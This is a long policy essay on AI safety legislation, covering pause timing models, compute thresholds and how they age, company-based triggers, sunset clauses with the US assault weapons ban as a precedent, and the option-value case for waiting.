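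Economic growth may eventually reduce the danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted that the danger will pass, without a strong defence, but they suggest that wealth could make it pass. As people grow richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. A government that responds to this will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may first rise with technology and then decline. Some economic models of pollution show the same pattern.

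This makes a decline plausible, but only if the government weighs safety against consumption sensibly and acts on its conclusions. Congress has not yet done so for frontier AI, although the United States is already one of the richest countries. Advanced AI might also reduce later dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If so, getting through the AI transition safely would be worth much more than getting through an ordinary dangerous decade.

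A supporter of a cheap law can accept Thorstad's whole argument. He disputes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but a law can be well worth its cost without that. If the hazard stayed at 2% for ever and the law added 59 days to the life expectancy of each of 340 million Americans, it would add about 55 million years of life in total. A law one hundredth as effective would still add about 550,000 years. Thorstad's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to justify very costly or oppressive measures by pointing to the trillions of people who might live later.

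### When a delay reduces total risk

Some temporary laws, such as Amodei's slowdown and Irreplaceable's halt, would work by slowing AI development. Slowing down clearly postpones some dangers, but it is harder to say whether it lowers the total risk.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, slowing down makes things worse. They assume that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so each level of technology adds risk in proportion to the time people spend at it. Slower progress means more time at every dangerous level. Stopping for good is worst, because the hazard then never falls and catastrophe becomes certain. They compare this with returning the world to 1924, which might make life safer at first but would mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the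 risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

This result doesn't apply directly to a law on frontier AI, because in the model all technologies speed up or slow down together, while such a law would slow one of them and let work on vaccines or computer security continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything.

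The result can also reverse when safety policy improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology. Slides that Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented in January 2025 include an example in which safety measures get better each year. If technology advances slowly enough, the hazards add up to a finite total and humanity has some chance of surviving. If it advances too fast for the safety measures, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Legislatures are more like this example than like the sensible government in the main model. Elections come on fixed dates however fast AI advances, and it takes years to train auditors and settle court cases. Slower AI development would give these institutions more time to catch up.

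Slowing development reduces the total step risk only if moving quickly makes each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard, or risk per unit of time, rise with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, slowing down leaves the total step risk unchanged, because people take the same steps at later dates. When ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the total. ζ could be this high if companies release new systems too quickly to learn from one before building the next. When ζ is below 1, slowing down increases the total. Nobody has measured ζ for AI.

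Gan's model adds what a company learns while it waits. His rule for a short pause is that the net value of one month is

m × A − w

where A is all the hazard still to come, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current model for that month. At the start of his scenario A is 1.386, m is about 0.086 and w is only about 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of the total hazard. By month 16 of the 18, the same pause does more harm than good. The model in use is already very dangerous, and little of the hazard remains for new research to reduce.

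In the scenario, a one-year pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan took the 40% from the AI Futures Project's own judgement and set the productivity of safety research to match it, so his comparisons between policies are more informative than this drop. If the company moves its computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause, then follows its original development schedule a year late, the probability falls to 15%.

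The same kinds of rule can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, guaranteeing minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research slows capability research and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late in the period, when each month is most dangerous.

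A one-year pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even when researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that total step risk does not depend on speed, but many people fear that a burst of progress after a pause would be especially dangerous. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both warn of this.

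A temporary slowdown may also be too short. Gan supposes that a regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below about 5% and to delay development by no more than a year. The most capable model in the scenario would then have to be about 57 times safer than it would be without safety research. Even if all computing power went to safety research, this would take at least 17 months at the productivity he assumes. If actual productivity is less than 57% of that, no policy can keep both promises. He notes that nobody has measured this productivity, so a legislature would have to set the length of a slowdown without knowing whether it was long enough.

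Bostrom asks how long a delay is worth having for people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most illnesses, so each year of delay would include deaths it could have prevented. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if the launch went well. If the only choices are to launch immediately or never, he finds that launching gives people a longer life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone is above about 97%.

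When he allows launching later, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. A short wait is enough if it improves very fast, and launching early is usually better if it barely improves, because waiting then gains little while people keep dying. The longest useful delays come at rates of improvement between these extremes, and in most of his cases they last less than ten years. Binder's model similarly implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves, in proportional terms, faster than other dangers accumulate.

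Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but set it aside. Including future generations would probably favour longer delays, because the deaths of people alive now during a few more years of waiting would weigh less against the loss of everyone who might live later. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. That is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who also favours a pause in many of his cases.

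He would place that pause late, after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they release it widely. AGI is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and he expects them to progress fastest in the first weeks and months. In most of the cases he considers, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years.

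In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is instead at the start, because he assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results stay useful. When he changes both assumptions, so that research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early findings become obsolete, the best time moves to month nine. But waiting until then gains only about three percentage points over starting at once. In his scenario, starting a slowdown too early loses a little of its value, but starting it in the last two months can increase the risk.

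Gan's timeline starts only when AI can fully automate software engineering. A slowdown that ended before then would protect people later only through the safety research it produced, so a law of this kind should require companies to spend the time on that research.

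## How AI safety laws go out of date and how they can be kept current

The calculations for a three-year law assumed it would last that long. In practice, a law on frontier AI can stay on the books for decades and still protect nobody because its definitions no longer cover the dangerous systems. The definition most likely to fail first is the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model.

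### Why legislators count computation

Legislators measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's SB 1047 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Critics of the bill objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the threshold would eventually cover far more than frontier models. A later amendment therefore added a second condition, that the computing had cost at least $100 million, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed, keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts additional duties on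 developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Nobody had shown that danger begins at either number. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that most supporters of SB 1047 treated 10^26 as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Compute was still a sensible measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that for several years models became more capable mainly because companies trained them on more data with more computing power. Researchers found that performance improved fairly predictably with scale, so a regulator could guess roughly what a training run would produce. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which only a few rich companies can buy and which governments can track. Companies also have to set computing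 power aside in advance, so they can tell early that a model will cross the threshold, as Recital 112 of the EU AI Act notes (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It is much harder to know what a model can do before it exists.

A numerical threshold also makes it clear which companies a law covers. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article in a Harvard technology law digest, criticises compute thresholds but accepts that companies need clear criteria for whether a law applies to them.

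### Too many models above the line, dangerous ones below it

One way a fixed threshold can fail is by covering more and more ordinary models as companies buy more computing power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. A law that covers so many models costs more to obey, and Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that it would also spread a small staff of regulators across systems that nobody is worried about.

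Meanwhile, training methods improve, so models need less computation to reach the same abilities, and a dangerous model may fall below the compute threshold. Newsom raised the problem of smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047, and a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek provided an example. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably crossed the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

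Changing the threshold can fix only one of these problems, and it makes the other worse. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local firms. By contrast, in a framework aimed mainly at the US government, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of California's, though only for companies above a certain size.

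Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. If legislators want to watch whoever is building the most advanced systems, it should rise as those systems grow. If they want to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall, because such a model does not become harmless when a stronger one comes out. A rising threshold still helps somewhat with the second aim. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the companies with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous capability first. If the law makes them report it, the government has some time to prepare before smaller developers can copy it.

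### How fast the line ages

If more efficient training cuts the FLOP needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a tenfold cut takes 1/log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP does what 10^26 did |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Published estimates span this whole range. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. That is close to a threefold improvement in efficiency a year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to fivefold.

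Aaron Scher estimated a much higher rate for 2023 to 2025, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), a blog post that he described as a quick analysis. His figures are higher because he asked how little compute later developers needed to match an existing model by any means, including work after the main training run and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. By contrast, Hans Gundlach and colleagues conclude in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. They attribute most of the historical gain to one design, the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

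The threefold figure is the best documented, but it mostly measures something narrower than a legislature needs. If a state wants to keep a dangerous ability away from careless developers, it doesn't matter whether they got it through a better algorithm or by copying. Scher asks the right question for that purpose, though his answer is the least tested. A legislature that plans on threefold should therefore be ready for its threshold to go out of date considerably faster.

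### Computation after training

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a system can do. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more time, so its abilities depend partly on inference compute, the computation used to run the model. Other leading companies soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

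A user can also run several dozen small models together. The group might be as dangerous as one large model, yet each model would fall below the threshold.

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that training on more data was producing smaller gains, though he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. The case against thresholds doesn't depend on it, because even if larger training runs keep improving models, a law that measures only training compute will miss any capability a company adds by using more compute for each answer.

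Training is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the main training run once took about 99% of the computation. By mid-2025, observers put the share of later refinement at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. It can also be unclear whether a developer should count a failed run that it had to restart, or the computation that produced its synthetic training data. The European Commission's *Recital 111* does count synthetic data generation. The question would be harder for a model that kept learning while customers used it, because if all that use counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually exceed the legal threshold.

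Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, would add another complication. A covered model might invent a far more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor with only 10^24 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover the successor because of its origin, and what should happen if people helped with the invention. A legislature could answer each question, but different states might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whatever counting method kept them just under the threshold.

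### What ages and what lasts

A law that names a particular test has much the same weakness as one with a compute threshold. Researchers released GLUE, a set of language tests, in 2018, and within about a year models had passed its human baseline. Models passed the human baseline on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in early 2021. If a law had used either test to define a powerful model, regulators would soon have been unable to tell from the scores which models were the most powerful.

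Other provisions hardly depend on the technology. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents, and to publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have protected employees who told the authorities that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An engineer could rely on that kind of protection in 2035 without revision to the law, whatever method her employer was using by then.

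An agency can last even longer, because its staff can learn. The EU's AI Office gained powers in July 2026 to open investigations, demand information and carry out inspections, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of these powers is tied to a particular way of building AI, but using them requires money and competent staff, which a single budget can cut.

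General legal standards age slowly too. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend relying on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Courts can apply a duty of reasonable care to machines that legislators did not foresee. The drawback is the vagueness that Frazier complained of in the RAISE Act. Lawsuits also usually come after someone has been hurt, so they are a poor defence against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Dickinson and Frazier accept that temporary statutes may be needed for new, systemic risks.

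Even a durable provision can fail early if it relies on a definition that goes out of date. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents, and a company becomes one only when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. If the most dangerous model of 2029 needs a tenth of that, its developer may not have to report incidents to the state. Legislators can limit this gap by setting the scope of each duty separately. An expensive audit needs a narrow definition, but a duty to report serious incidents costs almost nothing until one happens, so it could safely cover many more companies.

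### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build AI models instead of trying to decide which models are dangerous. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then apply to all of a company's work, including small models such as o1-mini.

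They think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole. Some of the dangers they describe in AI don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. A company might also use a model internally without releasing it. SB 53 partly addresses this last problem by requiring large developers to regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

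The strongest practical argument for their approach is that the list of companies spending billions on AI changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators can also follow those changes without technical training. But dollar thresholds go out of date too. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025, suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million. Less than a year later, the company's framework proposed $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in research spending. The fivefold increase in the revenue threshold could reflect the industry's growth or a shift at Anthropic toward preferring a narrower law.

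A small company with a dangerous model is a bigger problem for this approach. Suppose a firm spends $300 million a year and matches last year's frontier models through distillation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would miss it, and so would Anthropic's, which requires a company to pass both the size test and the compute test. A law could apply its heaviest duties to large companies and still let a regulator bring in a smaller one that had built something alarming. The EU has this second power, as Regnier pointed out, because the AI Office can designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its training compute. But Caputo doubts that the office could look closely at every candidate, and expects the compute threshold to decide most cases in practice.

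For the next few years, company size is probably the better main trigger for applying a safety law, because the biggest developers are likely to be the first to build models that pose new dangers. Company size becomes less useful as a trigger as cheaper models come to pose the same dangers.

### Who may change the number

Legislators who keep a compute threshold have to decide who can update it. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general similar power. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the Legislature has to pass them before they take effect.

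That keeps the decision with elected members but makes updates slower. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. An ordinary California bill passed that year takes effect the following January, so a new threshold would normally apply from 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed the law. If the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would have fallen more than tenfold by then.

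The European Commission has the legal power to move much faster. It may change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Yet the current threshold dates from negotiations in 2023. In February 2026 a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, twenty months after the Act entered into force, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Act's regular reviews don't force a decision on the threshold either. Under the European Commission's *Article 112* as it stood that spring, the yearly assessment covered banned practices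 and the list of high-risk uses, and a broader report was due only by August 2028.

Giving an official the power to update a number in a law is not enough, because any change helps some companies and hurts others, and leaving the number alone is usually easiest. A legislature could reverse that default by requiring the agency to publish a figure each year that takes effect unless legislators vote to reject it. Opponents would object that unelected staff could then widen the law without a vote. Limiting how far the number could move in one year would meet much of that objection.

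### Rules that switch themselves on

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators write future changes into the statute from the start. Stricter duties would apply automatically once AI reached a measurable threshold, and sliding scales could tighten other rules gradually as models became more capable. This would appeal to a divided Congress, which would have to agree only once. Members who think the danger is remote might vote for such a law because they expect its strict provisions never to apply. Companies would also know the future rules in advance.

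The weak point of capability triggers is measurement. A trigger tied to a test score goes out of date when the test does. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger tied to dangerous behaviour gives the company a reason not to look for that behaviour, and the public still relies on the companies for most of what it knows about their models. Anthropic expects its framework to move eventually from compute to capability thresholds, so the framework has to deal with this problem. Its main protection is outside testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would require each large developer to hire an independent evaluator, and would use ratings and assignment to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. If that worked, a company could no longer avoid a finding by declining to investigate. Capability triggers are therefore safer as a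 second stage, for companies that a simpler rule already covers.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a duty until the government is able to enforce it. A July 2025 version of SB 53 similarly postponed outside audits until 2030 to give a profession of AI auditors time to develop, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators later dropped the audits. The EU set fixed dates and had to postpone some duties in 2026, partly because standards bodies had missed two deadlines, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records. A sunrise clause would have avoided having to change the dates. But it could also let opponents block a law forever by refusing to fund the agency, so a sensible version would include a final date on which the duty begins even if the government isn't ready.

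### Sunset clauses and the assault weapons ban

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier favour such clauses because they think statutes are "sticky", meaning that businesses organise themselves around the rules and a bad law survives through inertia. If a law has an expiry date, its defenders have to show that it works. The expiry date also makes a mistake easier to undo, which matters to a legislature deciding whether to act now or wait.

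Jacob Gersen, a law professor at Harvard, examines laws that expire unless renewed in "Temporary Legislation" (*University of Chicago Law Review*, 2007). A temporary law makes the legislature decide twice, the second time after seeing the law in operation. It is also easier to pass, because opponents concede less, but supporters must win support for it again at renewal. Gersen thinks legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks, because that is when they know least and are most likely to overreact or choose the wrong remedy.

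Whether to accept a temporary law because it is more likely to pass depends on the odds of renewal. In the earlier example, a law costs $40 million to set up and then gains $30 million a year after running costs. Its net gain is $260 million over ten years but only $50 million over three. If a permanent version has a 20% chance of passing and a three-year version has a 70% chance, the permanent bill is worth $52 million on average and the temporary one, without renewal, $35 million. The two bills would be worth the same if the temporary law, once passed, had only about a 12% chance of being extended to ten years.

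The US ban on assault weapons shows how a sunset clause can work out badly for a law's supporters. In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic guns and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The law listed some guns by name and defined others by their features. A rifle with a detachable magazine, for example, was banned if it also had two features from a list that included a bayonet mount and a folding stock. This part of the ban was out of date almost at once, because manufacturers removed enough of these features to sell very similar rifles legally. People could also keep and resell the guns and magazines they already owned.

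Congress had ordered a study of the law's effects, which is the kind of retrospective review that Dickinson and Frazier recommend. The criminologist Christopher Koper published an updated assessment for the Justice Department's research arm in 2004. In the cities he examined, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by between 17% and 72%. But these weapons had been used in only a small share of gun crimes before the ban, and so many large magazines remained in circulation that he thought it too early to judge the main part of the law. He expected renewing the ban to have small effects on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure.

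In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for another ten years, and President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension. But the senators had attached it to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and they then voted down the whole bill. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired in September. A new ban failed in the Senate in 2013, and another passed the House in 2022 but went no further. Americans have since bought millions of the rifles, so a new ban would start from a worse position than the old one.

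An AI law could lapse even more easily, because the evidence at renewal would be weaker. Koper had thousands of crimes to count, whereas the illustrative law against a single catastrophe raised the chance of three years without one by little more than half a percentage point. After three such years, supporters could say that the law worked and opponents could say that nobody needed it, and the lack of a catastrophe would barely support either claim. A useful review would have to look at smaller things, such as reported incidents and whether companies had changed their plans because of the law. A lapse could also do permanent damage, since a company that published a dangerous model's weights during the gap could never recall every copy.

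Laws with sunset clauses don't always expire. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, a surveillance power with an expiry date, including in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Intelligence agencies use that power every day and lobby hard to keep it. An AI safety law may be harder to renew, because the companies it regulates know exactly what it costs them and most of the people it protects don't know that it has protected them.

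Legislators who need a sunset clause to win votes can still choose which provisions expire. They could let the compute threshold and the most expensive duties expire, and make incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the agency permanent. If they then failed to agree on a new threshold, the agency's latest recommendation could apply, so a deadlock would leave an imperfect threshold in place rather than none.

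## When waiting is the rational choice

Sunset clauses and adjustable thresholds make a law easier to correct after it passes. A legislature that doesn't yet know what to regulate could instead wait until it does. Some people who recommend waiting take the danger of AI seriously and fear that a badly designed law would waste the political support that a good one will need.

Anton Leicht made this case in *A Moving Target* in July 2025, just after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws. He compares AI regulators to the British commanders of Singapore, who prepared heavy guns for an attack from the sea and lost the city when the Japanese came overland. He says the EU's legislators had similar trouble: they wrote rules for particular uses of AI, hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models, and then needed a code of practice to adjust those rules when companies began to rely on computation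 after training. Leicht says he would not know whether an ideal US AI law should cover models, finished systems or companies.

Leicht doubts that anyone can predict the next change. Regulators can track who buys chips, but the same chips can serve many kinds of system. Effects on jobs and economic growth are easier to measure but may appear too late to be useful. A mistaken law could "calcify misguided barriers and spend valuable political capital".

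Governments have made such mistakes before. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point to the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping just before personal computers made most of it obsolete. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. A bad law can also do lasting damage. They suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power may have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels.

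Leicht may have overestimated how fast AI would change. In 2025 he thought it was heading towards agents that use a lot of computation to work on long tasks by themselves. That still described the leading systems well in December 2026. But one successful forecast is weak support for a detailed law, and there is also a more general economic argument for waiting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

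Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how valuable it will later be if left alone. A developer can build next year on land that she spares this year, but she can't restore a wilderness after building on it. If she expects to learn more by next year, sparing the land has an additional value, because she will still be free to use what she learns. They called this quasi-option value. A simpler name is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

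The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

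According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, waiting has option value only when there is uncertainty, a chance to learn more, and an action that is hard to reverse. A legislature that can't learn more by waiting will face the same choice later with no more information.

A large option value doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value can never be negative, but that acting at once may still be better. They describe it as a correction for decision-makers who forget that they could learn something by waiting. It works like a tax on the irreversible choice, and decision-makers should still make that choice if it is better after the tax.

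In both original examples, the irreversible act was building something, so option value favoured caution about development. Opponents of early AI laws instead treat the law as the act that is hard to undo. That can be reasonable, since statutes often outlive their usefulness. But human extinction, unlike a statute, can't be reversed, so any argument from option value has to count the options that could be lost by waiting as well as those that could be lost by legislating.

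### A law that may turn out to be a mistake

An example shows how much the difficulty of repeal matters. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would apply for two periods of a few years each. The danger it addresses has an even chance of being real. If the danger is real, the law brings a net benefit of 10 in each period. If it isn't, the law has no benefit and causes a net loss of 6 in each period. Everyone learns the truth at the end of the first period.

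If the legislature passes the law now and can never repeal it, the average result in each period is ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2. Over two periods the law is worth 4.

If the legislature waits, it gains nothing in the first period. It then passes the law only if the danger is real, for an expected gain of ½ × 10 = 5. Waiting therefore beats the irrevocable law, even though that law would do more good than harm on average.

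If the legislature can pass the law now and repeal it later, it does better still. It gains 2 on average in the first period. In the second, it keeps the law if the danger is real and repeals it otherwise, which is worth another 5, for a total of 7.

Most laws fall somewhere between irrevocable and easy to repeal. Let r be the probability that the legislature succeeds in repealing the law if it proves useless. The value of the flexibility lost by passing the law, which is the term I in the formula for net gain, is then:

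I = 3(1 − r)

The 3 is the even chance of losing 6 in the second period. The law's average gain in the first period, B − C, is 2. If passing it does no harm to the chances of a better law, so that D is zero, the net gain is:

G = 2 − 3(1 − r)

Passing the law now is better when r is above one third. The legislature doesn't need to be confident that it will correct a mistake, because the protection in the first period also has value.

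In practice, r varies widely. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination about two years after the governor signed it, so a state can correct a law quickly when companies and the governor both want a change. Congress is much slower. Winter and Bullock note that it enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

A slow legislature is also a problem for those who want to wait. The example assumed that the legislature would pass the law as soon as the danger proved real. If it has only a probability p of doing so, waiting is worth 5p, and even an irrevocable law is better than waiting when p is below 0.8. If passing a law later is as hard as repealing one, so that p equals r, passing it now is always better, by 4 − 2r. Critics who warn that gridlock would make a bad law permanent should therefore explain why it wouldn't also block the good law they are waiting for. One possible answer is that a visible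 danger can push legislators to act when a useless law would not.

### What changes the answer

The result also depends on when the danger comes and how people learn about it. The figures in the example fit a law that costs 6 in each period and prevents 16 of harm if the danger is real. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Pass now, with no chance of repeal | Pass now, free to repeal or replace | Wait |
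|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| The law prevents 10 more harm in period one if the danger is real | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| No danger until period two | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Only the law reveals the truth | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Even chance of passing the law later | 4 | 7 | 2.5 |
| A better law, gaining 14, will be ready in period two | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Passing the law becomes the better choice if it prevents slightly more harm in the first period. If its net benefit in that period when the danger is real were above 12 instead of 10, passing it would be better than waiting, even with no chance of repeal. If no harm could occur until the second period, waiting would be better even if repeal were easy, because the law would cause a loss of 6 in the first period and prevent nothing.

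The source of the new knowledge matters just as much. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which happens whether or not a project goes ahead, from dependent learning, which happens only if it does. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The case for taking at least some action is stronger when people can learn only by acting.

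Both kinds of learning are possible with AI. Researchers can test a public model without any new law, but a law that requires incident reports may be the only reliable way to learn how many security failures a company has kept secret. If the truth comes only from such reports, a legislature that waits still faces even odds in the second period, so waiting is worth 2 instead of 5.

For the cases in between, let q be the probability that the truth emerges without the law, and suppose the law would always reveal it. The term I is then 3(q − r). When q is smaller than r, I is negative, because the law adds more useful future choices for the legislature than it removes. Even an irrevocable law is better than waiting if q is below two thirds.

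Fisher and Hanemann add that it matters how much development people need before they learn anything. If one exploratory well is enough, there is no reason to drill fifty. Similarly, a legislature may learn most of what it needs from a duty to report incidents, without having to license every new model to find out whether licensing is necessary.

In the last row of the table, a better law will be ready later. Waiting for it scores 7, while passing an irrevocable law now scores 4. Passing a law now that can be replaced scores 9, because it provides some protection until the better law replaces it. The prospect of a better law is therefore a reason to wait only if today's law would obstruct it.

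Waiting is therefore most reasonable when little can go wrong in the meantime, the missing knowledge will arrive without the law, the law would be hard to undo, and the legislature has a good chance of passing a better one later. A federal licensing system for frontier models meets at least one of these conditions, since Congress would find it hard to undo, but it does worse on the others. Members who hold out for a strong federal law may have to wait until 2029, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it hard to argue that little can go wrong before then, although it is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. A state law on incident reporting meets hardly any of the conditions, because it produces the missing knowledge itself and the state can amend it fairly easily.

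### Building capacity before writing strict rules

Winter and Bullock base a strategy on this difference. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. They call the strategy "radical optionality" because they would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping good options available.

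Winter and Bullock's argument has four assumptions. The first is that there is a real chance within ten years of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that governments will eventually have to oversee it in some way, because it will have military as well as civilian uses. The fourth is that governments will need years to build the institutions for that. This last assumption separates Winter and Bullock from people who would simply wait. A legislature can postpone a decision about licensing, but it can't hire and train hundreds of experts within a week of deciding it needs them.

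They would start with laws that require companies to publish safety information and report more sensitive details to the government, and that protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers. Outside audits would come next. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis and more money. They also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

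These measures would cost companies little compared with licensing. Winter and Bullock describe a Biden administration proposal that would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the proposal after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Reporting also requires running tests and writing up the results, but frontier developers already do much of that.

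Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to preemption. If Congress overrides state laws before choosing a federal standard, states lose their ability to act, Congress may never replace their laws, and the decision would be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock would have Congress wait until some state laws prove needlessly burdensome and then override those. Option value is therefore a reason to be cautious about overriding laws as well as about passing them.

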